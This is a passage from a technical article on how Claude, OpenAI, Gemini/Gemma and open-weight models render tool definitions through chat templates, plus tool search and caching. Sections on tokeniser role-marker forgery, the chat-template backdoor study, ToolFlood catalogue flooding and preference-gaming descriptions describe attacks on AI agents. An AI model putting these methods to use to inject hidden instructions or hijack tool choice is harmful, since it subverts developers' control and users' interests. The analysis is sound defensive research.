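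The constitution's account of principals does not settle the matter either. Under that account, a tool description written by a stranger should count as input from a non-principal party. But Claude has to infer the source from context, and the description appears inside what looks like the operator's prompt.

The difference can matter even for a harmless instruction. In one of the constitution's examples, an airline's system prompt includes an instruction not to discuss the current weather. Claude should comply even without a stated reason, since the airline may not want to seem to predict flight delays. That reasoning would fail if the instruction appeared in the description of an outside company's tool, because the airline might not know it was there. Claude would have no reliable way to tell the two cases apart.

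The limits on what operators can instruct Claude to do offer some protection. If a tool description told Claude to send the user's private messages along with the location, Claude should refuse even if it believed the operator wrote the instruction. An instruction to prefer this weather tool to a competitor's is harder to catch, because an operator could have a good reason for it.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic supplies instructions with its own tools, so Claude could not safely ignore all such instructions. Willison counted 6,471 tokens about web search in the leaked Claude 4 prompt. Anthropic may also have given Claude more specific rules for third-party tool definitions. Askell and Carlsmith list tool integrations as a possible subject for further guidelines, and say Anthropic might use some guidelines in training without publishing them widely.

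Anthropic regulates third-party descriptions in its directory of connectors, which link Claude to outside services through MCP. It tells connector developers to describe what a tool does and not to tell Claude how to behave. It rejects descriptions that interfere with Claude's use of other tools, contain hidden instructions or try to override system instructions. Its Software Directory Policy also requires descriptions to match what the tool does. These rules govern which tools enter the directory, not how much authority a description has once Claude reads it. They suggest, though, that Anthropic doesn't count on Claude to ignore text that breaks them.

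Anthropic's *Connector verification* distinguishes verified connectors, which Anthropic has reviewed for quality and security, from community connectors, which have passed only automated checks. Users can also add custom connectors that Anthropic has not reviewed. In every case, the connector's developer can change its tools at any time.

Developers who use the API may never see the tool definitions they pass on. According to Anthropic's *MCP connector*, a developer can supply just a server's address, and the API fetches the tool list and makes every tool available by default. Since September 2026, a beta feature has let developers record and pin that list, so later changes on the server do not reach Claude.

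With Fable 5.2, the API returns an error by default if an unpinned tool list changes during a conversation and the developer's software sends back Claude's earlier thinking, as it normally should. A server can still change a description between conversations without triggering that error.

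## Google and the open-weight models: chat templates that can be inspected

Google, like OpenAI, doesn't publish how it renders prompts for its main models, but it does publish the format for its open ones. Developers use the Gemini models through an API and can download and run the smaller Gemma models. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek's models also have open weights. Downloads of open-weight models normally include the chat template, the program that renders the prompt, so anyone can check what it does with a tool definition. But each company that hosts such a model runs its own copy of the template, and anyone who republishes the model can change it.

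### The Gemini API

Google calls its tool definitions function declarations. According to Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, they use a subset of the OpenAPI schema format. OpenAPI is a standard for describing web services, and its schemas look much like JSON Schema. The weather tool fits this format once the developer removes its first line, `"type": "function"`. Google Cloud also documents a separate field for developers who prefer to supply JSON Schema.

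Google does not document the text Gemini receives. It counts descriptions and parameters towards the input token limit, so they evidently reach the model as tokens. But developers cannot look up whether they come before or after the system instruction, which role they have, or which parts of the schema the model receives.

Google does document four calling modes:

| Mode | What the model can produce | Does Google enforce the schema? |
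|---|---|---|
| `AUTO` | Text or a call | No |
| `VALIDATED` | Text or a call | Yes |
| `ANY` | Only a call | Yes |
| `NONE` | Only text | No calls to check |

With function declarations alone, the default mode is `AUTO`, so the model could pass kelvin as the temperature unit. If the developer adds a built-in tool such as Google Search, the default becomes `VALIDATED`. As with OpenAI's two APIs, a developer can gain or lose a guarantee without editing the tool definition. Google describes `VALIDATED` both as ensuring that calls follow the schema and as reducing malformed calls, so the guarantee is a little vague.

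Google describes `NONE` as equivalent to sending no declarations. If that is literally true, the mode removes a suspicious tool description from the context, which Anthropic's `none` probably doesn't. Google may only mean that the model won't make any calls. A developer could find out by comparing input token counts in `NONE` mode with and without the declaration.

### The weather tool in Gemma's format

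Gemma's format has changed quickly. In March 2025, Gemma 3 supported function calling only through prompt engineering, as Willison noted in *Function calling with Gemma*. The model had no special tokens for tools, and Google suggested two prompts that asked for calls in different styles.

FunctionGemma, a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, does have them. Google's *FunctionGemma formatting and best practices* uses a tool called `get_current_weather` with the same two parameters as the example here, so the rendering is easy to work out. In the version below, the parentheses stand for special tokens, each `~` stands for another, and the line breaks inside the declaration are only for legibility.

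```
(start of developer turn)
You are a model that can do function calling with the following functions
(start of declaration)
declaration:get_current_weather{
  description:~Look up the weather in a town or city right now.~,
  parameters:{properties:{
    location:{description:~Place name followed by its country, such as Paris, France~,
      type:~STRING~},
    unit:{description:~Unit for the temperature~,
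      enum:[~celsius~,~fahrenheit~],type:~STRING~}},
    required:[~location~],type:~OBJECT~}}
(end of declaration)
(end of developer turn)
```

Google trained FunctionGemma to use tools when the developer turn contains the first sentence, and tells developers to include it. If the user asks about the weather in Paris, the model should write `call:get_current_weather{location:~Paris, France~,unit:~celsius~}` between another pair of special tokens.

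The token shown as `~` encloses every string, which Google explains makes braces, commas and quotation marks inside the string count as literal text. This is a firmer boundary than the comment marks in OpenAI's Harmony format, because a tool author can type any punctuation but should not be able to type a special token. But like Harmony, the format does not show who wrote the description.

FunctionGemma also depends heavily on the wording of a tool's description. In Google's example, a user asks whether it is cold in Paris, and the only available tool's description mentions the current temperature. The model may answer that it cannot provide weather information. It calls the tool once the developer adds a sentence saying that the function can determine whether a place is hot or cold. A larger model would probably infer this without the added sentence.

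Gemma 4 keeps the layout of the declaration but replaces the special tokens and moves the tools to the system turn. In the running example in Google's *Funktionsaufrufe mit Gemma 4*, only one special token separates the end of the developer's text from the declaration. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, in advice about reasoning, refers in passing to "your other system instructions, such as tool definitions". This wording counts tool definitions as instructions, though it may not describe how Google trained the model.

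Gemma 4 has an unusual place for tool results, inside the model's own turn. After writing a call, the model writes the token that opens a tool response. The application then stops the model, runs the function and fills in the result. With the Gemini API, developers are instead meant to return results in a message with the user role. Google's formatting guides do not rank these roles, so it is hard to tell whether the difference affects how far a model trusts the result.

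The Gemma format is only weak evidence of how Gemini formats tool definitions. Its capitalised types, such as `STRING` and `OBJECT`, match the notation in the Gemini API. But Google has used three different formats for its open models in a short time, so Gemini could use a fourth.

### How a chat template builds the prompt

Most open models come with a chat template, a short program that turns a list of messages and tools into text in the model's input format. Developers usually write it in Jinja, a templating language with conditions and loops. Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing open models, maintains Transformers, a library that runs these templates.

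The exact format matters because a model learns it in training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of two models fine-tuned from Mistral 7B that mark user messages differently and would each perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. In *Best way to finetune for structured final output instead of plain text*, a Google employee explained that FunctionGemma has no separate component for reading tool definitions, only learned behaviour that depends on their exact format.

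A developer can give Transformers either a JSON definition or an ordinary Python function. Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains that, when given a function, the library reads its header and docstring (the explanatory text at the top of a function) but ignores the code inside. It moves the explanation of each parameter into that parameter's description and can turn a list of choices into an `enum`. Google's Python library for Gemini instead sends the whole docstring as the tool's description and leaves the parameter descriptions empty. The same weather function can therefore produce two different definitions, and any notes to colleagues in the docstring may end up in the prompt.

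The template then receives the tools as a list of JSON definitions and loops through the list, where it can copy each definition unchanged or translate it. According to Hugging Face's *Template writing*, Cohere's Command-R was trained with tools written as Python function headers, so its template converts the JSON definitions to that format.

A template can also leave things out. Hugging Face's guide includes a sample that would render the weather tool like this, between two tags:

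```
get_current_weather
location: Place name followed by its country, such as Paris, France
unit: Unit for the temperature
```

The sample template drops the tool's own description, the types, the permitted units and the fact that only `location` is required. It is a sketch, and a mismatched closing tag would stop it from running, but a working template could drop the same information without warning the developer.

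The software that runs a template can also change the prompt. Jinja has implementations in several programming languages, and a template that prints a definition directly may produce single quotation marks in one implementation and double in another. Some models have two templates, and according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library uses the one named `tool_use` if the request contains tools. Adding a weather tool can therefore change the format of the entire conversation.

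### Five formats compared

The templates for current and recent open models differ in where they put definitions and how they expect the model to write calls.

| Model | Form of the definition | Position | Form of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Google's compact notation | System turn, after the developer's text | The same notation |
| Qwen3 | JSON | System message, after the developer's text | JSON object with the name and arguments |
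| Llama 3.2 | JSON | First user message, by default | JSON object with the name and parameters |
| Kimi K2 | JSON | A separate system-type message before the conversation | Numbered identifier, then JSON arguments |
| DeepSeek V4 | JSON | A tools section in the system prompt | Tags for the tool and each parameter |

The lines that *Update chat_template.jinja* (hxt) removed from an older template show the Qwen3 format. They put the developer's system text first, then a heading for tools, then one line of JSON per tool. Qwen's documentation describes function calling as "essentially implemented using prompt engineering", and developers can assemble the text by hand.

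Kimi K2 uses the opposite order and, like Claude, reads the tools before anything the developer has written. *tokenizer.apply_chat_template is right*, a forum question about Kimi K2 Thinking, shows a rendered prompt that starts with a system-type message labelled `tool_declare`.

Meta's Llama 3.2 puts tool definitions in a user message. If a model ranks instructions by role, a sentence from the weather company would have the developer's rank in Qwen3 but only the user's rank in Llama 3.2. Mistral's 7B Instruct v0.3 also puts the definitions in a user message, but it uses the last one, so they move further down as the conversation grows. *Core components*, part of the documentation for the template-building library chat-bricks, lists all three positions as settings. A template author can therefore make a tool description appear to come from the developer or the user by changing one setting.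 How much that matters depends on what the model learned about roles in training.

Call syntax varies even within one model family. *支持的工具列表 & llm返回的工具调用*, xu-song's Chinese-language notes on tool formats, lists two syntaxes for Llama 3.2, one in JSON and one that resembles Python. Qwen3 used JSON, but Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 put the function name and each parameter in separate tags. Software that recognises only the older syntax will miss calls in the newer one, and the user may get the raw text of the call as an answer.

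DeepSeek V4 also uses tags. Each parameter tag has an attribute that marks the value as plain text or JSON, as the code in vLLM's *deepseek v4 encoding* shows. Like Claude's tags, these avoid the escaping that JSON requires, which Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* describes as a common source of errors.

DeepSeek released V4 without a Jinja template and supplied Python scripts and test cases instead. Others have since written their own versions. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, has one in Python, and Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF* includes a Jinja template that the company tested on more than 4,000 conversations. *dsml* (2026), a Go package, renders only the tool section and the calls because, according to its documentation, another copy of the rest would drift from the original.

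### The same model on different hosts

Moonshot AI measured the effects of such drift. After it released the weights of Kimi K2 in 2025, many companies offered the model through their own APIs, and users complained that its tool calls were unreliable. In response, Moonshot built the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from the company's own API.

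It uses two measures. The first is whether the host's model calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's. If TP is the number of requests for which both make a call, FP the number for which only the host does, and FN the number for which only Moonshot does, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN), and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of the host's calls whose arguments match the tool's schema. These are some of the results for the September version of Kimi K2 on November 15, 2025:

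| Where the model ran | F1 | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76.00% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |

An F1 of 80% is a good score here because the model's output is partly random, and Moonshot's own API averaged only 84% over several runs. Nebius's 50.60% is well below that, and its model made about half as many calls as Moonshot's. Moonshot needed both measures because every call on Groq was valid, but the model often made calls at different times from Moonshot's.

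Six entries in the full results have a schema accuracy between about 72% and 76%, while most of the others are above 96%. The gap suggests that these six lacked a component, most likely constrained decoding, which Moonshot advises hosts to add. The test cannot confirm the cause, since hosts may also differ in numerical precision, software version and settings. Moonshot also competes with the companies it tested, and F1 measures resemblance to Moonshot's own API rather than correctness.

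Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version, had a smaller spread in schema accuracy across hosts on the same date. Its lowest score was 83.05%, on a host called Chutes. The nominally identical model made 3,657 tool calls there, nearly twice the 1,958 it made on Moonshot's API.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published later with Kimi K2.6, expands the project with tests of image input, long outputs and coding. The company had traced many odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, but it also found "widespread" differences between hosts. It now gives hosts early access to new models so they can check their software before release.

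### Three faults in one setup

When an engineer first ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, the model made only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how the engineer found three separate faults.

The most serious problem was at the end of the prompt. A chat template normally finishes by opening the assistant's turn, so the model starts a reply. Kimi's template did this only if the software passed it a certain setting. For security, vLLM passed only the settings that a template function explicitly declared, and Kimi's function did not declare this one. So the prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model often continued the text instead of answering or calling a tool. The engineer located the problem by rendering the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text, which made most of the failures disappear.

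Another fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. A message with a tool call often has no other text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item, and the template, which was written for plain text, printed the list's programming notation into the prompt.

The remaining fault was in the parser, the code that extracts calls from the model's output. Kimi K2 identifies each call with a label such as `functions.get_current_weather:0`. If the conversation included labels from another system, the model sometimes imitated them and left out `functions.`, so the parser discarded the whole call. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming old labels before the model reads them. The model's reliability depended on this step, which vLLM lacked.

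After Moonshot and the engineer fixed the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls were still invalid, and some of those the engineer examined were to tools that the current request did not define. The model had picked up their names from earlier in the conversation, so leaving a tool out of a request doesn't always stop a model from trying to call it. Moonshot's API prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to allow only the tools in the request.

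Templates published by model makers can also have faults. Moonshot AI's changelog for Kimi K2 records a fix in July 2025 for a template bug that broke tool calls in longer conversations. *Fixed Chat Templates for Qwen 3.5 & 3.6*, by sudiptosarkar, lists problems with the official Qwen templates, such as tool calls that fail in C++ programs and an error when a request contains a developer message. A later edition, *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8 (v22.3)*, had gone through many revisions by August 2026. Replacement templates can also fail. In *Keeps emitting tool_call json into the context*, theliphant reported updating to one and finding that the model would stop at random and print a tool call as text.

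### Keeping ordinary text ordinary

A chat template usually produces a single string, which a tokeniser then divides into tokens. The template writes its special tokens as ordinary characters, which the tokeniser has to recognise and convert. If a tool description contains the same characters, a simple tokeniser will convert those into special tokens too, because the string doesn't record which parts came from the template.

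A hostile tool author could use this weakness to close the message that contains the definitions and open another in a different role. The model would receive genuine special tokens, so the forged message would be indistinguishable from a real one. In Gemma's format, the author could also end the string that holds the description, which the delimiter is meant to prevent.

A safer renderer inserts the template's markers by token ID and encodes text from other sources separately, with special tokens disabled. OpenAI's Harmony renderer encodes tool descriptions this way. Alternatively, a renderer can reject or escape any input that contains a reserved string.

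Moonshot changed its Kimi K2 tokeniser in July 2025 so that it could convert the text of special tokens, such as the end-of-sequence marker, to their token IDs. Software that renders a whole conversation as text needs this conversion, but then has to keep those strings out of messages, tool definitions and tool results, or disable the conversion for that content.

Separate encoding does not fully solve the problem, because a model may still respond to text that only looks like a role marker. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on an attack called ChatInject, which found that injected instructions succeeded more often when they imitated a template's markers.

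### Altered templates

Anyone who controls the template controls the whole prompt. The template can add or remove sentences, or rewrite a tool description after the developer has checked it. Unsloth uses this control to help developers. Its *FunctionGemma* explains that Unsloth's version of the model inserts the sentence that switches on tool use if the developer forgets it.

Fogel and colleagues studied what happens when a hostile person changes the template. They worked with GGUF, a format that packs a model's weights, tokeniser settings and chat template into a single file. Volunteers often produce these files instead of the model's maker, so many users download a model from someone other than its maker. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, which contained 3,130 distinct templates.

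The researchers added fewer than ten lines to a template and left the weights unchanged. The new lines checked the conversation for an ordinary phrase and, if it appeared, inserted a hidden instruction ahead of the developer's system prompt. Otherwise, the template produced the same text as the original.

They tested 18 models from seven families with the altered template, the phrase, both, and neither. With both, a hidden instruction to give wrong answers reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Either one alone made almost no difference. The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on four serving programs, including vLLM, and got similar results, as expected if each program runs the template faithfully.

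The hidden instruction could also redirect tool use. On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on AI agents, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral 8B, 69% with gpt-oss-20b and 19% with Qwen3-8B. The researchers attribute Qwen's lower figure to its reasoning, which often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens before the model acted. A defence that marks tool results as untrusted had no measurable effect, because the instruction was in the system message. On a second test, a different defence reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral 8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent could no longer complete any legitimate tasks.

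These models are fairly small, and newer ones might not simply follow an instruction that conflicts with the user's interests. But training a model to follow the instruction hierarchy could make this attack more effective, because the altered template puts its text at the top of it.

The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans, which look mainly for files that run harmful code on the user's computer. A flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running models, once let a template do this (CVE-2024-34359). A sandbox prevents it by restricting what the template's code can reach, but does not stop a template from changing the prompt, because that is a template's normal function.

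There is little evidence so far that anyone has used the attack outside research. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, which examines templates in public GGUF files, notes that an earlier post on the subject by Pillar Security, where Fogel and Cohen work, did not demonstrate a widespread exploit.

Users can compare a template with the one that the model's maker published, and 3,130 templates are few enough for Hugging Face to check them all. A difference doesn't necessarily mean tampering, since redistributors such as Unsloth change templates to fix real bugs. Someone has to read the template's code, because the altered template's output changes only when a particular phrase appears, and a few test conversations may not include it.

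## Large tool sets: loading definitions only when needed

A weather tool's definition takes up little of a model's context, but an application that connects to several MCP servers may collect hundreds of tools. By default, the model reads every definition before the user's question. OpenAI and Anthropic now let developers delay loading definitions until the model searches for them. Developers use this mainly to save tokens, but it also affects which tool authors' text the model reads, and when.

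### What a long list costs

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a post from November 2025, gives approximate token counts for a setup with five MCP servers:

| Server | Tools | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code hosting) | 35 | 26,000 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 11 | 21,000 |
| Sentry (error tracking) | 5 | 3,000 |
| Grafana (monitoring) | 5 | 3,000 |
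| Splunk (log analysis) | 2 | 2,000 |

The tool definitions total about 55,000 tokens, which costs 22 cents per request at the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A Slack tool averages about 1,900 tokens and a GitHub tool about 740, so the number of tools doesn't reliably indicate how many tokens their definitions use. Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own work.

An agent may send dozens of requests in one conversation, each with the definitions in it. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) writes the total as

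T = K × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N),

where K is the number of turns, N the number of tools and τᵢ the length of tool i's definition in tokens. With 120 tools of 395 tokens each and 30 turns, T is about 1.42 million tokens.

Long lists can also make models worse at choosing the right tool. OpenAI advises developers to start a turn with fewer than 20 functions, though it calls this "just a soft suggestion". According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude's choices get worse at 30 to 50 tools. In *HumanMCP* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right tool for 98.4% of requests when it had 10 to choose from, and 88.2% when it had 100. All three models in the test were small, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is also old.

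The number of tools may matter less than how similar they are. *RS-Claw* (2026) tested an agent that analyses satellite images. Its accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added more tools for the same field, but not when they added unrelated ones. Training on the tools also matters. In *TimeART* (2026), increasing the number of data-analysis tools from 5 to 21 lowered accuracy from 43.5% to 40.3% for a Qwen3 8B that had not been trained on them, but raised it from 48.5% to 57.1% for a model that had.

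### Caching and `allowed_tools`

Prompt caching avoids much of the cost in the formula above by letting a provider reuse its stored work on the beginning of a prompt. That work is valid only up to the first change in the prompt, because a model's computation for each token depends on all the tokens before it. Claude's prompt starts with the tool definitions, so adding a tool halfway through a conversation means Anthropic has to process everything after the new definition again.

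OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) lists input at $2.50 per million tokens and cached input at $0.25, a tenth of the price. Anthropic charged the same fraction in 2025. At that rate, the 1.42 million tokens would cost about as much as 185,000 at full price, excluding any charge for storing them. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching cut API costs by 41% to 80% on long agent tasks across four models from three providers. It also found that caching the whole context could slow responses, because the provider then stores tool results that later requests may never need.

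Even with caching, the 120 definitions occupy 47,400 tokens of context in every request, and the model still has to choose among them.

Developers therefore have a reason to keep the tool list unchanged even when they want to limit what the model can do. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting lets them send the same full list each time and name the tools that the model may call at that moment. The cache stays valid because the definitions haven't changed. For example, a travel application could include both `get_current_weather` and a booking tool but allow only the first until the user has chosen a destination.

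The booking tool's description also stays in the prompt, as it probably does with Anthropic's `none` setting, so `allowed_tools` offers little protection against a malicious description. Removing the tool does protect against one, but it requires rebuilding the cache once.

### Tool search at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a feature for GPT-5.4 and later models. The developer adds a tool called `tool_search` to the request and marks others with `defer_loading: true`. Suppose a travel application has put `get_current_weather` and several forecast tools in a namespace called `weather`, and has deferred them all. When a user asks about Paris, the exchange goes like this:

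1. The model reads the name and description of the `weather` namespace, but nothing about the individual tools in it.
2. It writes a search call that names `weather`.
3. The API returns the full definitions of the deferred tools and adds them to the end of the context.
4. The model calls `get_current_weather` as usual.

This happens within one response, and the tools remain available in later turns. Because the definitions go at the end, everything before them stays in the cache. If the developer later removes a loaded tool, the cache becomes invalid from that point on.

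In OpenAI's example, the second step, search, only involves the model picking a namespace from those it has already seen. The model therefore relies on each namespace's description to know what is inside. OpenAI recommends keeping these descriptions short and putting no more than nine functions in each namespace.

Developers can also defer a single function without a namespace. The model then sees the function's name and description from the start, and only the parameter schema loads later. This saves fewer tokens than deferring a whole namespace, and if a third party wrote the definition, its name and description are always in the model's context.

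In a second version, the application runs the search. The model writes a search call with arguments the developer has specified, such as a goal in plain words. The application then looks for suitable tools and returns their definitions, which can include tools that were not in the original request. OpenAI treats this as an advanced workflow and tells developers to check the schemas carefully and "only expose trusted tool definitions".

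### Tool search at Anthropic

The developer sends every tool definition with each request, including up to 10,000 deferred ones, but Anthropic's API leaves the deferred ones out of the system prompt. At first, Claude sees only the search tool and any tools the developer has not deferred. Claude might not know that a deferred weather tool exists, so Anthropic suggests naming the available tool categories in the system prompt and keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded.

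Developers can choose between two search tools. With one, Claude writes a regular expression. With the other, it writes a query in ordinary language, and the API ranks the tools with BM25, a standard formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query. Both search the names and descriptions of tools and their parameters.

For the Paris question, Claude might search for "weather". The API returns references to the matching tools, five at most unless Claude sets a higher limit. Each reference contains only a tool's name, and the API replaces it with the full definition before Claude continues. The definition of `get_current_weather` therefore appears in the conversation after the user's question, and the cached system prompt is unchanged.

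The API repeats this replacement on every later request, using the definitions sent with that request. If the weather company edits its description and the developer passes on the new version, the new text presumably appears where the old text was, as if it had been there all along.

Many coding agents work this way. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent normally loads only tool names and server instructions when a session starts. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex defers MCP tools by default and searches them with BM25. Another agent, Hermes, starts deferring when the definitions from MCP servers and plugins would exceed 10% of the context window. Anthropic's software kit for building agents has an automatic setting with the same threshold.

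### Measured effects

Both companies have compared tool search with loading everything at the start:

| Model | Date | Accuracy, all tools loaded | Accuracy, tool search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | November 2025 | 49% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Same | Same |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI used 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a public benchmark, with 36 servers connected. The benchmarks differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, search improved accuracy much less for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4, and GPT-5.4 did as well with every function in its context as with search. Stronger models may handle long lists better. If so, cost will become the main reason to defer loading definitions.

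The token savings are clearer. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, the context used before any work began fell from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, which includes the definitions of a few tools found by searching. OpenAI's reported reduction of 47% is smaller partly because it covers all the tokens used in a task, including the model's answers and the tool results.

Searching for tools adds a step before the first call, and the model can't use a tool the search misses. Anthropic's search returns an empty list when nothing matches, and Claude might then respond as if no suitable tool exists.

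### Writing code against the tools

Another way to save context is to let the model write a script that calls the tools. Suppose a user wants to know which of 50 cities is warmest. With ordinary tool calls, 50 weather reports pass through the model's context. With Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, the API turns `get_current_weather` into a Python function, and Claude writes a script that calls it for each city and prints the warmest. The script runs in a sandbox, pausing whenever it needs a result from the developer's software, and only its printed output enters Claude's context.

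On complex research tasks, this reduced average token use from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of knowledge retrieval rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. An instruction hidden in one of the 50 weather reports would also be less likely to reach Claude, since the script would probably keep only the temperature.

Programmatic calling mainly reduces the tokens used by tool results, and Claude still needs the definition to know how to call the function. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* proposes reducing the tokens used by definitions as well. The host turns each tool into a small code file and sorts the files into one folder per server. The model lists the folders, opens the files it needs and writes code that uses them. In Anthropic's example, which is illustrative and not a benchmark result, this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

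Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, applied the idea to its own API in February 2026. Its MCP server gives the model just two main tools, `search` and `execute`, which both accept JavaScript. In *Code Mode*, Carey describes a request to protect a website from an attack that floods it with traffic. The model first writes code that filters a machine-readable description of the API's more than 2,500 operations and returns a short list of relevant ones. It then writes code that calls them.

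The two definitions use about 1,000 tokens. Cloudflare estimates that a separate tool for each operation would use 1.17 million, or 244,000 if the schemas included only required parameters. The second figure is a fairer comparison, since few developers would load every optional parameter of 2,594 tools. The saving is still more than 99%. But it applies to one company's server, and an agent that connects to ten such servers still loads ten sets of definitions.

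Running code written by a model is riskier than passing along a structured call. Anthropic says it requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which add work for the developer. Cloudflare's sandbox has no file system and blocks outside connections by default, and Cloudflare keeps the user's login credentials out of the generated code. These measures limit what a bad script can reach, but they don't prevent it from making a permitted change to the user's account that the user didn't want.

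In *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) prefers the simpler approach of giving his coding agents command-line programs instead of MCP tools. An agent can look up a program's options when it needs them. Carey objects that this approach requires shell access, which exposes much more of the computer than a sandbox does.

### The authority of a late definition

Deferred loading offers some protection against tool poisoning, because the model never reads a hostile description if it never looks up that tool.

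Tool authors may still get text into the model's context before a tool is needed. Claude Code loads servers' instructions at the start of a session, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes that a server's author can mark a tool to load immediately. In recent versions, users who know about this mark can override it.

A definition that arrives late in a conversation could carry more weight because of its position. OpenAI lets developers add tools at a chosen point in a conversation and tells them to give the item that adds the tools the developer role. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the later of two conflicting messages of equal rank takes precedence. Read literally, these rules would let a third party's tool description override the developer's original instructions. OpenAI does not document which role a definition has when it arrives through tool search.

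Anthropic doesn't say how Claude should rank a definition that loads late either. The definition appears where a search result would, and Anthropic has trained Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results. But Claude has to rely on the definition to use the tool, so it can't treat the text as mere information about the outside world.

The code-based methods avoid part of this problem. When a model opens a tool file or filters Cloudflare's API description, the text comes back as an ordinary tool result, and neither company wants its models to follow instructions in tool results. The model can still learn from the text how to make a call. It would take experiments to find out whether models are actually more careful with descriptions they read this way.

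### Crowding out honest tools

Search software, as well as the model, now uses a tool's description, and developers can tailor the description to the search. Anthropic advises them to add keywords that match how users describe their tasks. Dishonest developers can also follow this advice, though it is sensible for honest ones.

In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) tested an attack on tool search that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The search compares embeddings to find the tools closest in meaning to a request. The attacker publishes many tools whose names and descriptions are close in meaning to a range of likely requests. If the search returns five tools and all of them belong to the attacker, the definitions of legitimate alternatives never reach the model.

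The researchers used ToolBench, a catalogue of 11,759 tools, and ten kinds of task. They designed the hostile tools with one set of requests and tested them on another. Adding an average of 145 hostile tools, about 1.2% of the catalogue, filled all five places for 91% of the test requests. The agent chose a hostile tool for about 95% of requests with each of the three OpenAI models tested. Adding tools at random had almost no effect.

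They then tried six defences against an attack with 100 hostile tools, with GPT-4o as the model:

| Defence | Requests where the agent chose a hostile tool | Requests where all five results were hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Filter for hidden instructions | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Embeddings combined with BM25 | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| Favouring varied results | 74.6% | 40.2% |
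| Ranking partly by reputation | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 41.4% | 0% |

The first column can be lower than the second because the agent sometimes called no tool. The filter failed because the descriptions contained only text that matched the requests, with no instructions to the model. Limiting each publisher to two tools worked best, but the test put all the hostile tools under one account. Jawad and Brunel note that an attacker with a few accounts could get around the limit unless accounts are hard to fake.

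These results do not carry over directly to the providers' own search tools. Anthropic's match words or patterns, although developers can supply their own embedding search. OpenAI's hosted search starts from namespaces. Both search only the tools in the developer's request, so an attacker would first have to get many tools onto that list. The danger is greater for an application that searches an open catalogue. Jawad and Brunel list several, including the official MCP Registry, where anyone with a free account or a cheap domain name can publish a tool and, by default, nobody reviews it first.

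## Experiments on the wording and format of definitions

A supplier can draw calls away from a competitor's tool by rewording its own tool's description or renaming a parameter, without flooding the catalogue with tools. In experiments that don't involve an attack, several research groups have measured this effect by changing a tool's definition but not the tool itself, and others have tested whether better descriptions or a different format help a model complete more tasks.

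### Two tools for the same job

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues gave a model a request and two equivalent tools, one with its original description and one with an edited version. They then counted the calls to each. Some edits added information, such as a usage example. Others added only praise or credentials, such as claims that the tool was the most effective one for the purpose, was actively maintained or had many users.

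In one of these contests, GPT-4.1 called the edited tool in 78.3% of 516 cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. With the most effective wording, both GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B called the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. The model had no way to check whether the credentials were true.

Models also have preferences when nobody has edited the descriptions to influence them. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five real services, each group doing one job such as weather forecasting. They wrote 100 requests per group and ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once. They measured bias as

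δ = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|,

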